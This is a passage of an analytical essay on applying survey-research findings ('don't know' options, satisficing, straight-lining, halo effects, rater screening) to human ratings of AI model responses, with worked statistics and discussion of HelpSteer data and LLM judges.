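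This experiment is the closest of the three to rating a model's response. Questions about the European Commission or nanotechnology rely on what people already know, but everyone in the oil-spill survey had just heard the information they needed to judge a single proposal. A rater likewise has the user's question and the model's answer on the screen, so never having thought about the topic is a poor reason not to score the stain advice. A rater may still be unable to judge the database code, because nobody explains it to them the way the interviewers explained the oil-spill plan to non-experts.

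The oil-spill survey also varied whether people voted aloud or by secret ballot, and more people abstained in secret. Krosnick and colleagues see this as a sign of satisficing, since people have less reason to make an effort when nobody can see their answers. Alternatively, people with no opinion may find it easier to admit this in private, which would fit the embarrassment that Sturgis and colleagues found in Britain. Both explanations predict more abstention in secret, so the result does little to distinguish between them.

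The third survey, conducted by telephone, has better evidence for satisficing. Offering the option raised no-opinion answers from 6% to 29%, and more people chose it towards the end of the interview, when they were probably more tired. People who reported putting little effort into their answers also chose it more often, but this is weaker evidence because someone who has nothing to say about a topic will also report little effort.

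Across the surveys, less educated people were more likely to take the option, which both accounts predict.

### How much can "no difference" show?

The main argument against offering a "don't know" option is that the remaining answers got no better, but a study can miss an improvement because the study is too small. Krosnick and colleagues examined this with a simulation that replaced no-opinion answers with random ones. The simulation indicates how large a drop in quality to look for if everyone who chose the option would otherwise have answered at random.

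In the oil-spill survey, that drop would have been small. Without the option, 95.3% of people voted, and adding it raised abstentions by 12.5 percentage points. So even if everyone who voted only because the option was missing had been guessing, they would have made up only about 13% of the votes and made the effect of price about 13% weaker.

That effect is hard to detect. Suppose support among careful voters falls from 60% at a low price to 40% at a high one. If 13% of votes were cast at random, the drop would be about 17.4 points instead of 20. With 1,000 people, 250 at each price in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two drops would be about 6 points, more than twice the 2.6-point effect. Researchers would detect the effect only about 7% of the time, barely more often than they would get a significant result by chance. To detect it 80% of the time, they would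 need roughly 44,000 people.

Consistency over time is a more sensitive test. Suppose people's answers in two interviews correlate at 0.6. If an eighth of those people instead answered at random both times, the correlation would fall to about 0.53. With 500 people in each group, a test using one question would detect this drop about 40% of the time, and a test combining several questions would detect it more often.

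These sample sizes are invented, but they suggest that the election panel's null result deserves more weight than the oil-spill one. The election panel is reasonable evidence that the option didn't remove much noise. The oil-spill result doesn't rule out that many of the extra voters were guessing, but the same arithmetic suggests that even if they all were, they did limited damage.

### When people know nothing about the topic

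Other comparisons of survey questions give conflicting evidence on whether the option helps. Frank Andrews found in 1984 that questions with an explicit "don't know" category had higher validity and less error, and called the effect clear and consistent. But Alwin and Krosnick studied 96 questions and found that those with the category were no more reliable than those without it. Both studies compared different questions, so differences in topic or wording could explain either result.

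The case for a "don't know" option is strongest when people can't have an opinion. For *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Six of the organisations didn't exist. Half the participants saw a "don't know" option, while the others could only skip the question. The option reduced invented opinions by about 35 percentage points on average. The share of people who gave an opinion fell from about 85% to 63% for the fictitious "Environmental Court", and from about 40% to roughly 8% for the equally fictitious "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation".

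Of the people who couldn't say "don't know", 69% invented a positive view of the Environmental Court and 17% a negative one, presumably because the name sounds worthy. The foundation's name gives no such clue, and fewer people gave an opinion on it. A rater who can't follow the database code may similarly respond to the tidy layout or the confident tone. If so, the guesses would raise scores as well as add noise.

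Respondents also invented opinions faster, on average, than they admitted having none. Andersen and colleagues conclude that inventing an opinion is a form of satisficing, at least online, where there is no interviewer to impress. If so, a hurried rater without a "cannot judge" button can still save effort by making up a rating.

Market researchers often ask people about things they haven't heard of, and Dolnicar and Grün, in *Including Don't know answer options in brand image surveys improves data quality*, firmly support offering a "don't know" option. Rating a brand you've never bought is probably more like scoring unfamiliar code than voting on a plan someone has just explained to you.

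### Recent tests

Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) reports experiments in online panels in the United States and Australia. Without a don't-know option, 34% of Americans said they had some confidence in the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and 42% said they had "not too much". When people could say they had never heard of Modi, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, respectively. The shares with a lot of confidence or none hardly changed.

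Almost a third of the sample seems to have expressed a moderate view of Modi when, given the option, they would have said they didn't know him. This supports Converse more than satisficing theory, because "never heard of this person" is a factual claim, and a lazy respondent who had heard of Modi would have to lie to choose it. The moderate answers weren't exactly false, though, since people can truthfully say that they have "not too much confidence" in a stranger.

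Offering a "don't know" option also drew people away from a true midpoint. Australians rated China's universities from "the best" to "the worst" compared with those of other wealthy nations. The share answering "average" fell from 47% to 33% when the form also offered "not sure", and for Chinese entertainment it fell from 40% to 27%. Sturgis and colleagues, by contrast, had found in Britain that the option left midpoint answers almost unchanged.

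Pew Research Center tested whether offering a "don't know" option would distort comparisons between countries, and found that it mostly didn't. The option changed Americans' expressed confidence in the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, by 11 points, but confidence ranged from 16% in Argentina to 76% in the Netherlands, so the broad pattern across countries remained. Developers often compare models whose scores are much closer together than those countries' figures, so an 11-point shift could reverse their order. Pew now leans towards offering the option in its online international surveys, but it did not test whether the remaining answers were more accurate.

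A smaller comparison, published in 2024, reached the opposite conclusion. It used 14 identical seven-point questions from three American online surveys of about 200 people each, run in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Only the last two had a don't-know box. The share of neutral answers didn't differ significantly, and the write-up concludes that the box is unnecessary because the midpoint, 4, serves the same purpose.

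That conclusion doesn't follow. With 200 people in each survey, a neutral share of 25% would have to change by about 8 or 9 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The surveys also took place in different years, and one used a different panel company, so the box may not explain any difference between them. The write-up is also unclear about whether the comparison used the 4s alone or the 4s plus the "don't knows". If the 4s and "don't knows" together matched the earlier 4s, then some of the earlier 4s probably came from people who didn't know, and the box was separating them out, which would be a reason to keep it.

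### Some people guess and others skip the work

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also had a "don't know" option, and they chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. The share answering "don't know" was highest for the estate tax, at 38.5%.

Across all eight policies, offering a "don't know" option moved the balance between support and opposition by only about one point, which wasn't significant. But Elkjær and Wlezien also asked five factual questions about politics, and the option made more difference among people who did badly on them. Without the option, these people split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax, as they would if many were guessing. When it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Their answers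 also moved away from an even split on four of the other seven policies, though not always significantly.

From these shifts, Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when they couldn't. The figure was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. Multiplying these figures by how many people in each group would take the option gives a rough idea of what the option gains and loses:

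| | Would say "don't know" | Guesses removed, as a share of all answers | Real opinions lost, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| Least informed | 22.5% | 16% | 6% |
| Best informed | 10.7% | Under 1% | 10% |

For well-informed people, a "don't know" option loses real opinions and removes almost no guesses. For poorly informed people, it removes more than two guesses for every real opinion lost. These estimates assume that people who had an opinion but chose "don't know" to avoid the work hold the same views, on average, as those who still answered when offered the option. That may be wrong, and the figures vary a lot between policies, but they explain why researchers studying different topics and people could reach opposite conclusions.

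The "cannot judge" button is therefore more useful for the database answer than for the stain advice, and more useful with a general pool of raters than with database engineers. Having the engineers rate the database answers would help more than either version of the form.

Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by Adam Berinsky showing that people use "don't know" to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects like racial integration. Even expert raters may similarly choose "cannot judge" to avoid giving an awkward low score, for example when a response is polite but plainly wrong about a sensitive subject. This would bias the remaining scores upward.

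### Letting people skip is not the same

Some forms have no don't-know button but let people leave a question blank. Hardly anyone leaves one blank online. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, people without the button skipped 10 questions out of 19,240.

*Public opinion without opinions* (van de Maat, 2019) reports a Dutch experiment with 5,728 people that compared four ways of handling "don't know" answers. People failed to give an opinion 16% of the time when both the question and the list of answers mentioned "don't know", and 14% when only the list did. The figure fell to 1% when people could skip questions but had no "don't know" button, even though the introduction told them that skipping was allowed. A fourth group had to answer every question. A rating form that allows blanks therefore collects nearly as many guesses as one that forces an answer, and the number of blanks is a poor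 guide to how many raters didn't know enough to judge.

### Asking which way they lean

A developer who doesn't want to lose ratings could ask anyone who presses "cannot judge" for their best guess. Kuha, Butt and colleagues tested this approach in *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse* (2017), using face-to-face interviews with 4,470 people in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal. The form didn't offer "don't know", but people could still say it. For a random three-quarters of the sample, the interviewer responded to a "don't know" by asking for "the answer that comes closest to what you think" and repeating the question.

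About half of those who had said "don't know" now gave an answer. To judge the quality of these answers, the researchers estimated each person's underlying attitude from their answers to related questions, then checked how closely the prompted answers matched it. Comparing the prompted answers with everyone else's would not have been enough, because people who hesitate may hold different views.

On questions of opinion, the prompted answers were poor. For three of the five questions, they had no detectable relation to the attitude the question was meant to measure, and many were midpoints. When asked whether there were too few benefits for people in real need, someone with average attitudes had a 5% chance of choosing "neither agree nor disagree" if they answered straight away, and a 53% chance if they answered only after the prompt. Each question had fewer than 90 prompted answers, so a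 weak relation could have gone undetected, but the shift towards the midpoint was clear.

Prompting people to guess worked better for questions about facts, such as how many people in every hundred were unemployed. Those guesses carried some information, though on two of the three questions they were worse than unprompted answers. If this applies to ratings, asking raters "which way do you lean?" about helpfulness would turn many "cannot judge" answers into 3s. Asking them to guess whether the code would run might be more useful.

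This result conflicts with satisficing theory less than it seems to. The people in this study said "don't know" without being offered it as an option, so most probably meant it. A visible "don't know" button also attracts people who could have answered, and they may give better answers when someone urges them to answer.

Online forms can press people more gently, with a pop-up that appears when they try to move on without answering. Ghassim (2025) tested this in *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality*, with 32,319 people in ten countries. Among those who had no don't-know option, the pop-up prevented between 10% and 47% of skipped answers, depending on the question. It didn't change the share of correct answers to a question about the location of the International Monetary Fund's headquarters, and Ghassim concludes that such requests don't harm quality.

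The pop-up produced too few extra answers for us to tell much about whether the people who gave in to it knew the answer. It typically increased the number of answers by less than one percentage point. If half of all answers were correct before, and every extra answer were wrong, the share of correct answers would fall only from 50% to about 49.6%.

### Asking why, and how sure

"Cannot judge" can mean that the rater can't read the code, that the user's question is unclear, or that the guidelines don't cover the case. A developer would need to find another rater in the first case and rewrite the guidelines in the last. If raters also gave their reason, which takes one more click, the developer would know which to do.

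Asking for a reason may also discourage raters from using the button to save time, because it is no longer the quickest option. Specific reasons are also harder to give dishonestly. "I don't know this programming language" is either true or false, like "never heard of this person" in the survey about world leaders, while "not sure" could apply to almost anyone. However, raters in a hurry may choose 3 instead, since that needs no explanation. None of these experiments tested this, so a project would have to check whether its share of 3s rises when it starts asking for reasons.

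The other approach is to ask every rater for a score and, separately, how sure they are, so that nobody has to choose between guessing and leaving a blank. A rater could give the database answer a 3 and mark it "not very sure", and the developer could decide later how much weight to give the score.

Elkjær and Wlezien asked people how sure they were of each answer, from 1 ("not sure at all") to 4 ("extremely sure"). People who were offered a don't-know option but gave an answer were surer on average than people who weren't offered one. The difference was largest on the estate tax, where the averages were 3.39 and 3.0. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that the option removes non-attitudes. But it would also happen if the option attracted people with real opinions they weren't very sure of, because such opinions take the most effort to work out.

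The bigger problem is that people overstate how sure they are. On the estate tax, 79% of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it, yet 38.5% of people said "don't know" when offered that option. Even if everyone who declined the option was sure of their answer, some people who would have chosen it must have said they were at least fairly sure when it wasn't offered. A confidence question would therefore miss some of the people who would choose "don't know", so it works better alongside that option than in place of it.

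A confidence question also adds work. If raters score helpfulness, correctness and clarity and then say how sure they are of each score, they answer six questions instead of three, and tired raters will be tempted to click "fairly sure" every time. Asking about confidence once per response would add only one question.

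## How can straight-lining be told from honest agreement, and what does it do to the data?

Many rating forms ask for more than one score. A form for the stain advice might ask about helpfulness, correctness, clarity, tone and completeness, each from 1 to 5. A rater who answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 may have judged each attribute and found the advice equally good on all five, or may have clicked straight down the column. Survey researchers call identical answers to every item in a set straight-lining. It is the extreme form of non-differentiation, which also covers answers that are nearly all the same.

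In the survey Krosnick and Alwin analysed, almost 10% of people gave the same rating to all thirteen qualities of children, and another 11% did so with only one or two exceptions. All thirteen qualities are desirable, so people could save effort by rating them all extremely important.

Krosnick and Alwin then checked whether these people had distorted the results. In earlier studies, parents had ranked the qualities, and those who valued conformity tended to value self-direction less. In the ratings, the estimated correlation between the two values was only −0.12, and removing the perfect straight-liners did not change it. They went on to remove people who had rated all but one quality the same, then all but two, and so on. Once they had removed everyone who gave eight or more qualities the same rating, over 40% of the sample, the correlation was −0.47. They concluded that satisficing can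 dramatically distort findings.

Some of that change could come from the method, though. If people rate two qualities from 1 to 5 completely at random, the ratings are uncorrelated. But if a researcher then deletes everyone who gave both qualities the same rating, the correlation among the rest is −0.25, because the deleted people include those who rated both very high or both very low. Agreement with the ranking studies doesn't settle this, since moving one quality up a ranking always pushes another down. The link between education and valuing self-direction is better evidence of distortion. It grew from 0.15 to 0.35 in size, even though the rule for removing people took no account of their education.

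### Measuring how much the scores vary

The simplest measure is the longest run of identical answers. Another is the standard deviation of one rater's scores,

s = √(Σ(x − m)² / k),

where x is each score, m is the rater's average and k is the number of scores. The third is the differentiation index,

D = 1 − Σp²,

where p is the share of the rater's scores at each point of the scale. D is the chance that two of the scores, drawn at random with replacement, will differ. For the scores 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, two-fifths are 4s and one-fifth each are 2s, 3s and 5s, so D = 1 − (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.72. The most that five scores on a five-point scale can reach is 0.8.

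| Scores | Longest run | Standard deviation | Differentiation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 5, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.48 |

The measures disagree on the last two rows. The rater who gave four 4s and a 1 has a higher standard deviation than the rater who used four different scores, but a much lower index. The zigzag in the last row has the highest standard deviation, although it could easily come from someone clicking buttons without judging the responses. Krosnick and Alwin point out that a person's ratings vary most when half are at the top of the scale and half at the bottom, which distinguishes between responses only coarsely.

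The choice of measure can also change a finding. The variance of people's ratings did not differ significantly between parents and non-parents, but the index was slightly lower for parents (0.43 against 0.48).

For model ratings, it helps to calculate these measures over a whole shift as well as for each response. A rater who gives one response all 4s and the next all 2s has an index of 0 both times but is clearly reacting to something, while one who gives two hundred responses in a row all 4s probably isn't.

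### When identical scores are honest

Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, define valid straight-lining as identical answers from someone who reads the questions carefully and answers truthfully. To see how often this happens, they simulated people answering five questions about satisfaction with life. Each simulated person has a true level of satisfaction, η, and forms a private answer to each question,

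X* = λη + ε,

where λ is how closely the question reflects the true level and ε is random error. The person then picks whichever of six options covers that private answer. Nobody in the simulation saves effort.

Even so, 7.3% of these people gave five identical answers. The figure rose to 11.4% when Reuning and Plutzer made the random errors smaller, and to 16.3% when they also made the questions more valid. Better questions produce more straight-lining because people should give the same answer to five good measures of the same thing.

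Reuning and Plutzer say that removing the 16.4% of people who straight-lined in the real survey they were imitating might remove mainly careful respondents. That seems too generous, because their simulation reached 16.3% only with better questions than the real ones. The version matched to the real data gave 7.3%, which would leave more than half of the actual straight-lining unexplained.

How suspicious a straight line is depends on the questions. *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time* (Schonlau and Toepoel, 2015) compared ten sets of questions in a Dutch online panel. On sets where identical answers made sense, between 14.5% and 46.2% of people straight-lined in the first year. For example, someone who isn't religious could honestly say "no" to believing in Adam and Eve, the Bible, the Koran and so on. Fewer than 2% straight-lined on sets where identical answers made little sense,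 such as rating their confidence in sixteen institutions, from the Dutch parliament to the United Nations, on an eleven-point scale.

A safety checklist for model responses is like the religious questions. If a form asks how much hate speech, violence, profanity and illegal advice the stain answer contains, a careful rater will answer "none" four times. Scores for helpfulness, correctness, clarity, tone and completeness fall somewhere in between. A very good answer deserves a 5 on all of them, but it would be odd if every mediocre answer deserved the same score on all five.

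### One impression behind every score

A rater can also read the whole response, think about it and still give nearly identical scores, because one overall impression influences all of them. Someone delighted by the vinegar tip might overrate the advice for correctness and completeness. This is the halo effect, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces back to Thorndike's 1920 work on human ratings. Unlike low-effort straight-lining, the halo effect can occur even when raters are careful, so telling them to try harder may not remove it.

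High correlations between attributes don't prove a halo, since good qualities often go together. A student who argues well probably also has decent grammar. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove this real overlap from the scores that trained human raters and judge models gave to student essays. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the rater and the difficulty of the attribute, then correlated the part of each score the model didn't predict. If a rater's leftover for grammar tends to be high when the leftover for argument is high, the rater may be letting one impression affect both.

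On two sets of essays, the human raters' leftovers correlated at 0.36 to 0.59, which suggests a sizeable halo. But when Sunkavalli analysed the same raters without the judge models, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.26. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the analyst defines the essay's true quality, and figures from different studies aren't comparable.

Experiments avoid this problem by changing something that shouldn't affect the ratings. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had a language model rate business models and sometimes told it that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed one. The endorsement shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The business model hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from the endorsement.

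An irrelevant cue can raise some scores and lower others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied whether a label attributed a research proposal to the judge model or to another source. The label raised scores for overall quality, novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. A developer who looked only for scores that rise together would miss the drop in feasibility.

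### Telling the cases apart

A developer can run the same kind of test on human raters by planting a flaw that affects one attribute. Suppose that one version of the stain advice recommends a cold hand wash, and another version is identical except for the 40-degree machine wash. Three raters might score correctness, clarity and tone like this:

| Rater | Cold hand wash | 40-degree machine wash |
|---|---|---|
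| Judges each attribute separately | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Lets one impression colour everything | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Clicks down the column | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

All three raters straight-line on the sound version, so only their ratings of the flawed version differ. The flaw has to be one that any attentive rater would recognise, because someone who knows nothing about wool would also give the flawed version three 4s. Raters who see both versions may notice the trick, so it is safer to show each version to a random half of the raters, or to plant different flaws in different responses.

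An easier test is to include reversed items, which are questions where a high score means something bad, such as "How much unnecessary material does the response contain?" In Reuning and Plutzer's simulation, reversing one of the five questions eliminated about 98% of valid straight-lining, and only 0.14% of careful people still gave identical answers. Almost anyone who straight-lines on such a form is therefore either not reading or misreading the question.

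A reversed item can expose a row of 5s, but a row of 3s remains ambiguous because someone who is neutral on every question can honestly choose the midpoint each time, whichever way the questions run. In a version of the simulation with a neutral option and reversed wording, 1.6% of careful people straight-lined the middle, and this rose to 4.0% with better questions.

Straight-lining where it makes no sense can also come from ignorance. In *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response*, Atkeson and Adams used a 2012 American election survey that asked people to place themselves, Barack Obama, Mitt Romney and the two parties on a scale from liberal to conservative. They classed people who kept choosing the same point as satisficers. Their own opinions on abortion didn't differ significantly from everyone else's, but they were much less likely to say that Obama thought abortion should always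 be legal (46% against 66%). Atkeson and Adams attribute this to low effort on hard questions. We'd also expect it from people who don't follow politics and don't know where either candidate stands. A rater who gives the database answer 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 may likewise not know enough to judge it.

Answer times can add to the evidence if the developer accounts for response length. The average response in HelpSteer2 has about 1,490 characters, or roughly 250 words, which takes about a minute to read at an ordinary pace. A rater who submits five scores after eight seconds can't have read a response of that length. A rater who spends the same time on 50-word and 500-word responses is probably not reading the long ones.

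If several people rate the same responses, a developer can also look for halo without planting anything. Suppose Anna's scores for correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.8, and her helpfulness scores correlate with Ben's at 0.55. The developer can correlate Anna's correctness scores with Ben's helpfulness scores. Anna's overall impression can't influence Ben's scores, so a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the two attributes really do go together, while 0.2 would mean that most of Anna's 0.8 comes from halo or straight-lining. The test fails only when the same irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, impresses both of them.

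### Why the data look more reliable

Random clicking makes ratings less consistent, so a developer will probably notice it, but straight-lining can make them more consistent. Suppose that raters score each response on five attributes. For 80% of raters, the five scores are unrelated. The other 20% pick one number for each response and use it for all five attributes. Both groups have the same average and the same variance, σ², on every attribute.

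For the careful 80%, the covariance between any two attributes is 0. For the straight-liners, the two scores are always identical, so the covariance is σ². In the combined data,

covariance = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × σ² = 0.2σ²,

and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 0.2. When the items have equal variances and all correlate at r, Cronbach's alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (5 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56.

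Without the straight-liners, alpha would be 0. The fifth of raters who straight-lined make five unrelated scores look like a mediocre but usable scale. If every rater straight-lined, and they didn't all choose the same number, alpha would be 1.

The size of the effect depends on which number the straight-liners choose. If they always click everyone else's average, the correlation stays at 0. If they always click 4 while the others average 3 with a variance of 1, the correlation is about 0.17 and alpha is 0.5, because the straight-liners' scores are above average on every attribute.

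Straight-lining can also hide a real trade-off. Suppose careful raters tend to score more complete answers as less clear, with a correlation of −0.25. With 20% straight-liners, the combined correlation is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 = 0. The developer would conclude that more complete answers are no less clear. A reward model trained on the five scores would learn the same thing.

### What the HelpSteer correlations show

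The two HelpSteer datasets are a good place to look for this, because raters scored every response on five attributes. *HelpSteer* and its successor, by Wang and colleagues, report how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

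The bottom row's correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness suggests that straight-lining was uncommon in HelpSteer2. If a fifth of the scores came from straight-lining, and careful raters saw no link between the two attributes, the correlation should be about 0.2. Under the same assumptions, 0.06 would allow for about 6% straight-lining. The share could be higher if careful raters disliked long-winded answers, and a correlation of about −0.17 among them would be enough to hide a fifth. But Wang and colleagues had already discarded about half of all annotations, so many of the worst raters were probably gone.

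The form discourages straight-lining because complexity and verbosity are descriptive scales. A 4 means expert vocabulary or a particularly lengthy answer, which is not necessarily good, so these scales work a bit like reversed items. In one example from the guidelines, a model answers a yes-or-no question with the single word "No". The correct ratings are 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. Giving every response five 4s would mean that every response was excellent, very long and written in expert vocabulary.

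The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness is harder to interpret, because either a halo effect or the definitions of the two ratings could explain it. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and the top score for correctness requires the response to have done everything the user asked. A response that met that standard would almost certainly be helpful. HelpSteer2 also used at least three raters per response, and combining their scores would raise the correlation by cancelling some random error.

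Whatever the cause, the helpfulness and correctness scores are nearly duplicates. In the first dataset, all four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness). The other three attributes add almost nothing to the prediction, although they may still be worth collecting for their own sake.

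Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, because modern models rarely write incoherently. Most raters who give every response a 4 for coherence are right, so a run of 4s is weak evidence of how much effort they made.

Raters seem to notice separate qualities when they have to explain themselves. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), people compared two responses and wrote a sentence or two justifying their preference. About half of these justifications used words about correctness, about half used words about coherence, and nearly a third mentioned length or detail. Counting keywords is crude, and comparing responses is a different task from scoring one. But requiring a sentence about the lowest or highest score might be a useful check on raters whose five scores always match.

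### Laying out the form

A grid with attributes down the side and scores across the top makes it easy to click down a column. Reuning and Plutzer report from earlier research that straight-lining is more common in grids, though it also occurs when the same questions appear one at a time. Whether people answer on paper or on a screen seems to matter less. In *Straightlining*, Kim, Dykema and colleagues compared several measures of straight-lining in surveys that used both. The University of Wisconsin Survey Center's *New Findings Suggest Straightlining Behavior is Stable across Mail and Web Forms* reports no significant difference between the two on any of those measures.

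Asking for one score at a time may also reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judge models score the same essays again, with a separate request for each attribute. The median correlation between leftovers fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. This may not carry over to human raters, because a judge model has no memory of the previous request, while a person who scores clarity a minute after correctness still remembers being annoyed by the 40-degree wash.

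To get the same separation with people, a developer could have different raters score different attributes. This costs more, since five people have to read each response instead of one. As a compromise, each rater could score a whole batch for correctness and return to it later for clarity, but the rater may skim the second time.

Another option is to make the form more pleasant. In *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, Celino and Re Calegari (2020) built a survey that looks like a chat, with buttons for the answers. People preferred it to an ordinary questionnaire, and it produced higher-quality answers with the same reliability. However, the novelty might wear off for someone who has to rate three hundred responses this way.

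Experience seems to make straight-lining worse. In the Dutch panel, the share of people who gave all sixteen institutions the same confidence rating rose from 1.0% in the first year to 3.1% in the seventh. Rates at least roughly doubled on nearly all the question sets where identical answers made little sense. The increase continued for at least three years, both on yearly questionnaires and on a short set of evaluation questions that followed almost every survey. Raters who use one form all day might show the same increase much sooner, so a project should keep checking people who did well in their first week.

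### Screening without losing careful raters

Excluding raters who give suspicious ratings may also remove many careful raters. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 raters carelessly click the same answer down the column, and that a rule catches 80 of them. The rule also flags 7% of the careful raters, about the rate of valid straight-lining in Reuning and Plutzer's basic simulation. Of the 143 raters excluded, 63 (44%) would be careful ones. With a reversed item on the form, the rule would flag only one or two careful raters.

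Wrongly excluding people can also bias the results. Reuning and Plutzer used their simulated people to estimate how much past discrimination lowers life satisfaction. All of them answered carefully, so removing the straight-liners could only do harm. It shrank the estimated effect by 13% in the basic simulation and by 24% when the questions were better.

Careful straight-liners are mostly people with extreme opinions, and their answers provide much of the information about what drives those opinions. In model ratings, an honest 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 goes to the best responses and an honest 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 to the worst, so a developer who deletes both makes good and bad models look more alike.

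Speed limits cause similar trouble if they are the same for every response. A ten-second minimum is far too short for the database answer and too long for the single word "No". A limit based on length is fairer. Recording times in the background is also better than locking the submit button, because a rater who can't submit yet can look at their phone until the button works. Excluding fast answers may not change much. Schonlau and Toepoel describe an analysis of German and American election surveys in which straight-lining was the strongest indicator of speeding, but dropping the speeders left the main conclusions intact.

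An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, such as "Please choose 2 for this item". These checks catch people who aren't reading at all, but a rater can pass them and still skim the responses. Careful raters also sometimes fail them. If a careful rater has a 5% chance of failing each check, about 10% of careful raters will fail at least one of two checks, and 23% at least one of five. A project that excludes people after a single mistake will therefore lose more careful raters as it adds checks.

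A planted flaw is a better check because it tests the rating task itself. It also shows how far a rater's scores move, which is more informative than a pass or fail. Deciding whether to drop suspect ratings or give them less weight is easier with several kinds of evidence about each rater than with one failed check.

### Raters who ask a language model

A rater who wants to save effort can now paste the response into a chatbot and copy its scores. The usual screens are unlikely to catch this, because the scores vary between attributes and drop when the response contains an obvious mistake, and the rater can wait a plausible time before submitting them. The chatbot can also pass an attention check such as "Please choose 2 for this item".

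Sunkavalli's essay study gives some idea of what scores copied from a model would look like. On the same essays and attributes, the median correlation between residuals was 0.19 for the judge models and 0.37 for the human raters. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unsettled, but a developer who screened for non-differentiation could easily prefer the copied scores to the human ones.

Nine of the twelve models were also consistent enough with themselves that a single set of scores met the usual standard for reliability (0.80 on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable). So if three raters secretly use the same chatbot, they will tend to agree. If many raters on a project do this, filtering by agreement, as Wang and colleagues did, would keep the copied scores and might discard those from people who did the rating themselves.

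Scores copied from a model still have some value. On four sets of English essays, the best judge models' scores correlated with a trained rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a second trained rater. But a developer who wanted a model's scores could have bought them directly for much less. Copied scores would also make a test of how well a judge model matches human opinion misleading, since some of the "human" scores would come from another model.

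Models differ in how harshly they score, which may help to identify raters who copy their scores from a chatbot. On the Brazilian essays in the study, marked out of 1,000, the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average, one by 133 points. A developer could score a sample of responses with the popular chatbots and look for raters who match one of them much more closely than they match other people. The developer could also check whether several raters become harsher on the day a chatbot is updated. Neither pattern would prove copying, because a careful rater may agree with the model.

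Planted flaws can help here too, if the developer first tests them on the popular chatbots and keeps the ones that the chatbots miss but attentive people notice. The developer will need to replace them as the models improve. Telling raters what help they may use is also worthwhile. Looking up whether wool shrinks at 40 degrees, even with a chatbot, is part of doing the job properly, and a blanket ban would discourage that too.

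## Do findings about survey opinions hold for ratings of model responses?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people answering questions about politics, science or themselves. Someone who scores the stain advice has just read it, has guidelines that define a 3, is paid to score it and may score two hundred more responses that day. Any of these differences could change how often people choose the middle, say they can't judge or stop trying.

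Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that developers should use survey research when they collect labels for training models. Labelling looks much like a web survey on screen, and labellers can skip the same mental steps as respondents. But survey respondents answer many different questions, usually about themselves, and finish when the questions run out, while labellers judge one similar item after another and often decide for themselves when to stop. The aim of a survey is to estimate what a population thinks, whereas a developer wants patterns that predict the labels of new items.

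Eckman and her co-authors offer much of their advice as hypotheses. For example, they suspect that simpler instructions would produce better labels, but know of no research on this. The differences between surveys and ratings of model responses are therefore worth considering one at a time.

### How a rating task differs from a survey

These are predictions, based on the survey evidence and on how rating projects work:

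| Feature of the task | Middle scores | "Cannot judge" | Low-effort scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response is on the screen | Fewer from people with no opinion, more from people with mixed feelings | Fewer | More if the response is long |
| Some attributes have a right answer | Fewer for single facts | More if the rater can't check | Fewer if raters expect to be caught, more if checking is slow |
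| Raters are paid and make hundreds of judgments | More, if the middle is also the usual score | Depends on whether it pays | Probably more |
| Guidelines define each point | Fewer | More | Fewer if raters read them |

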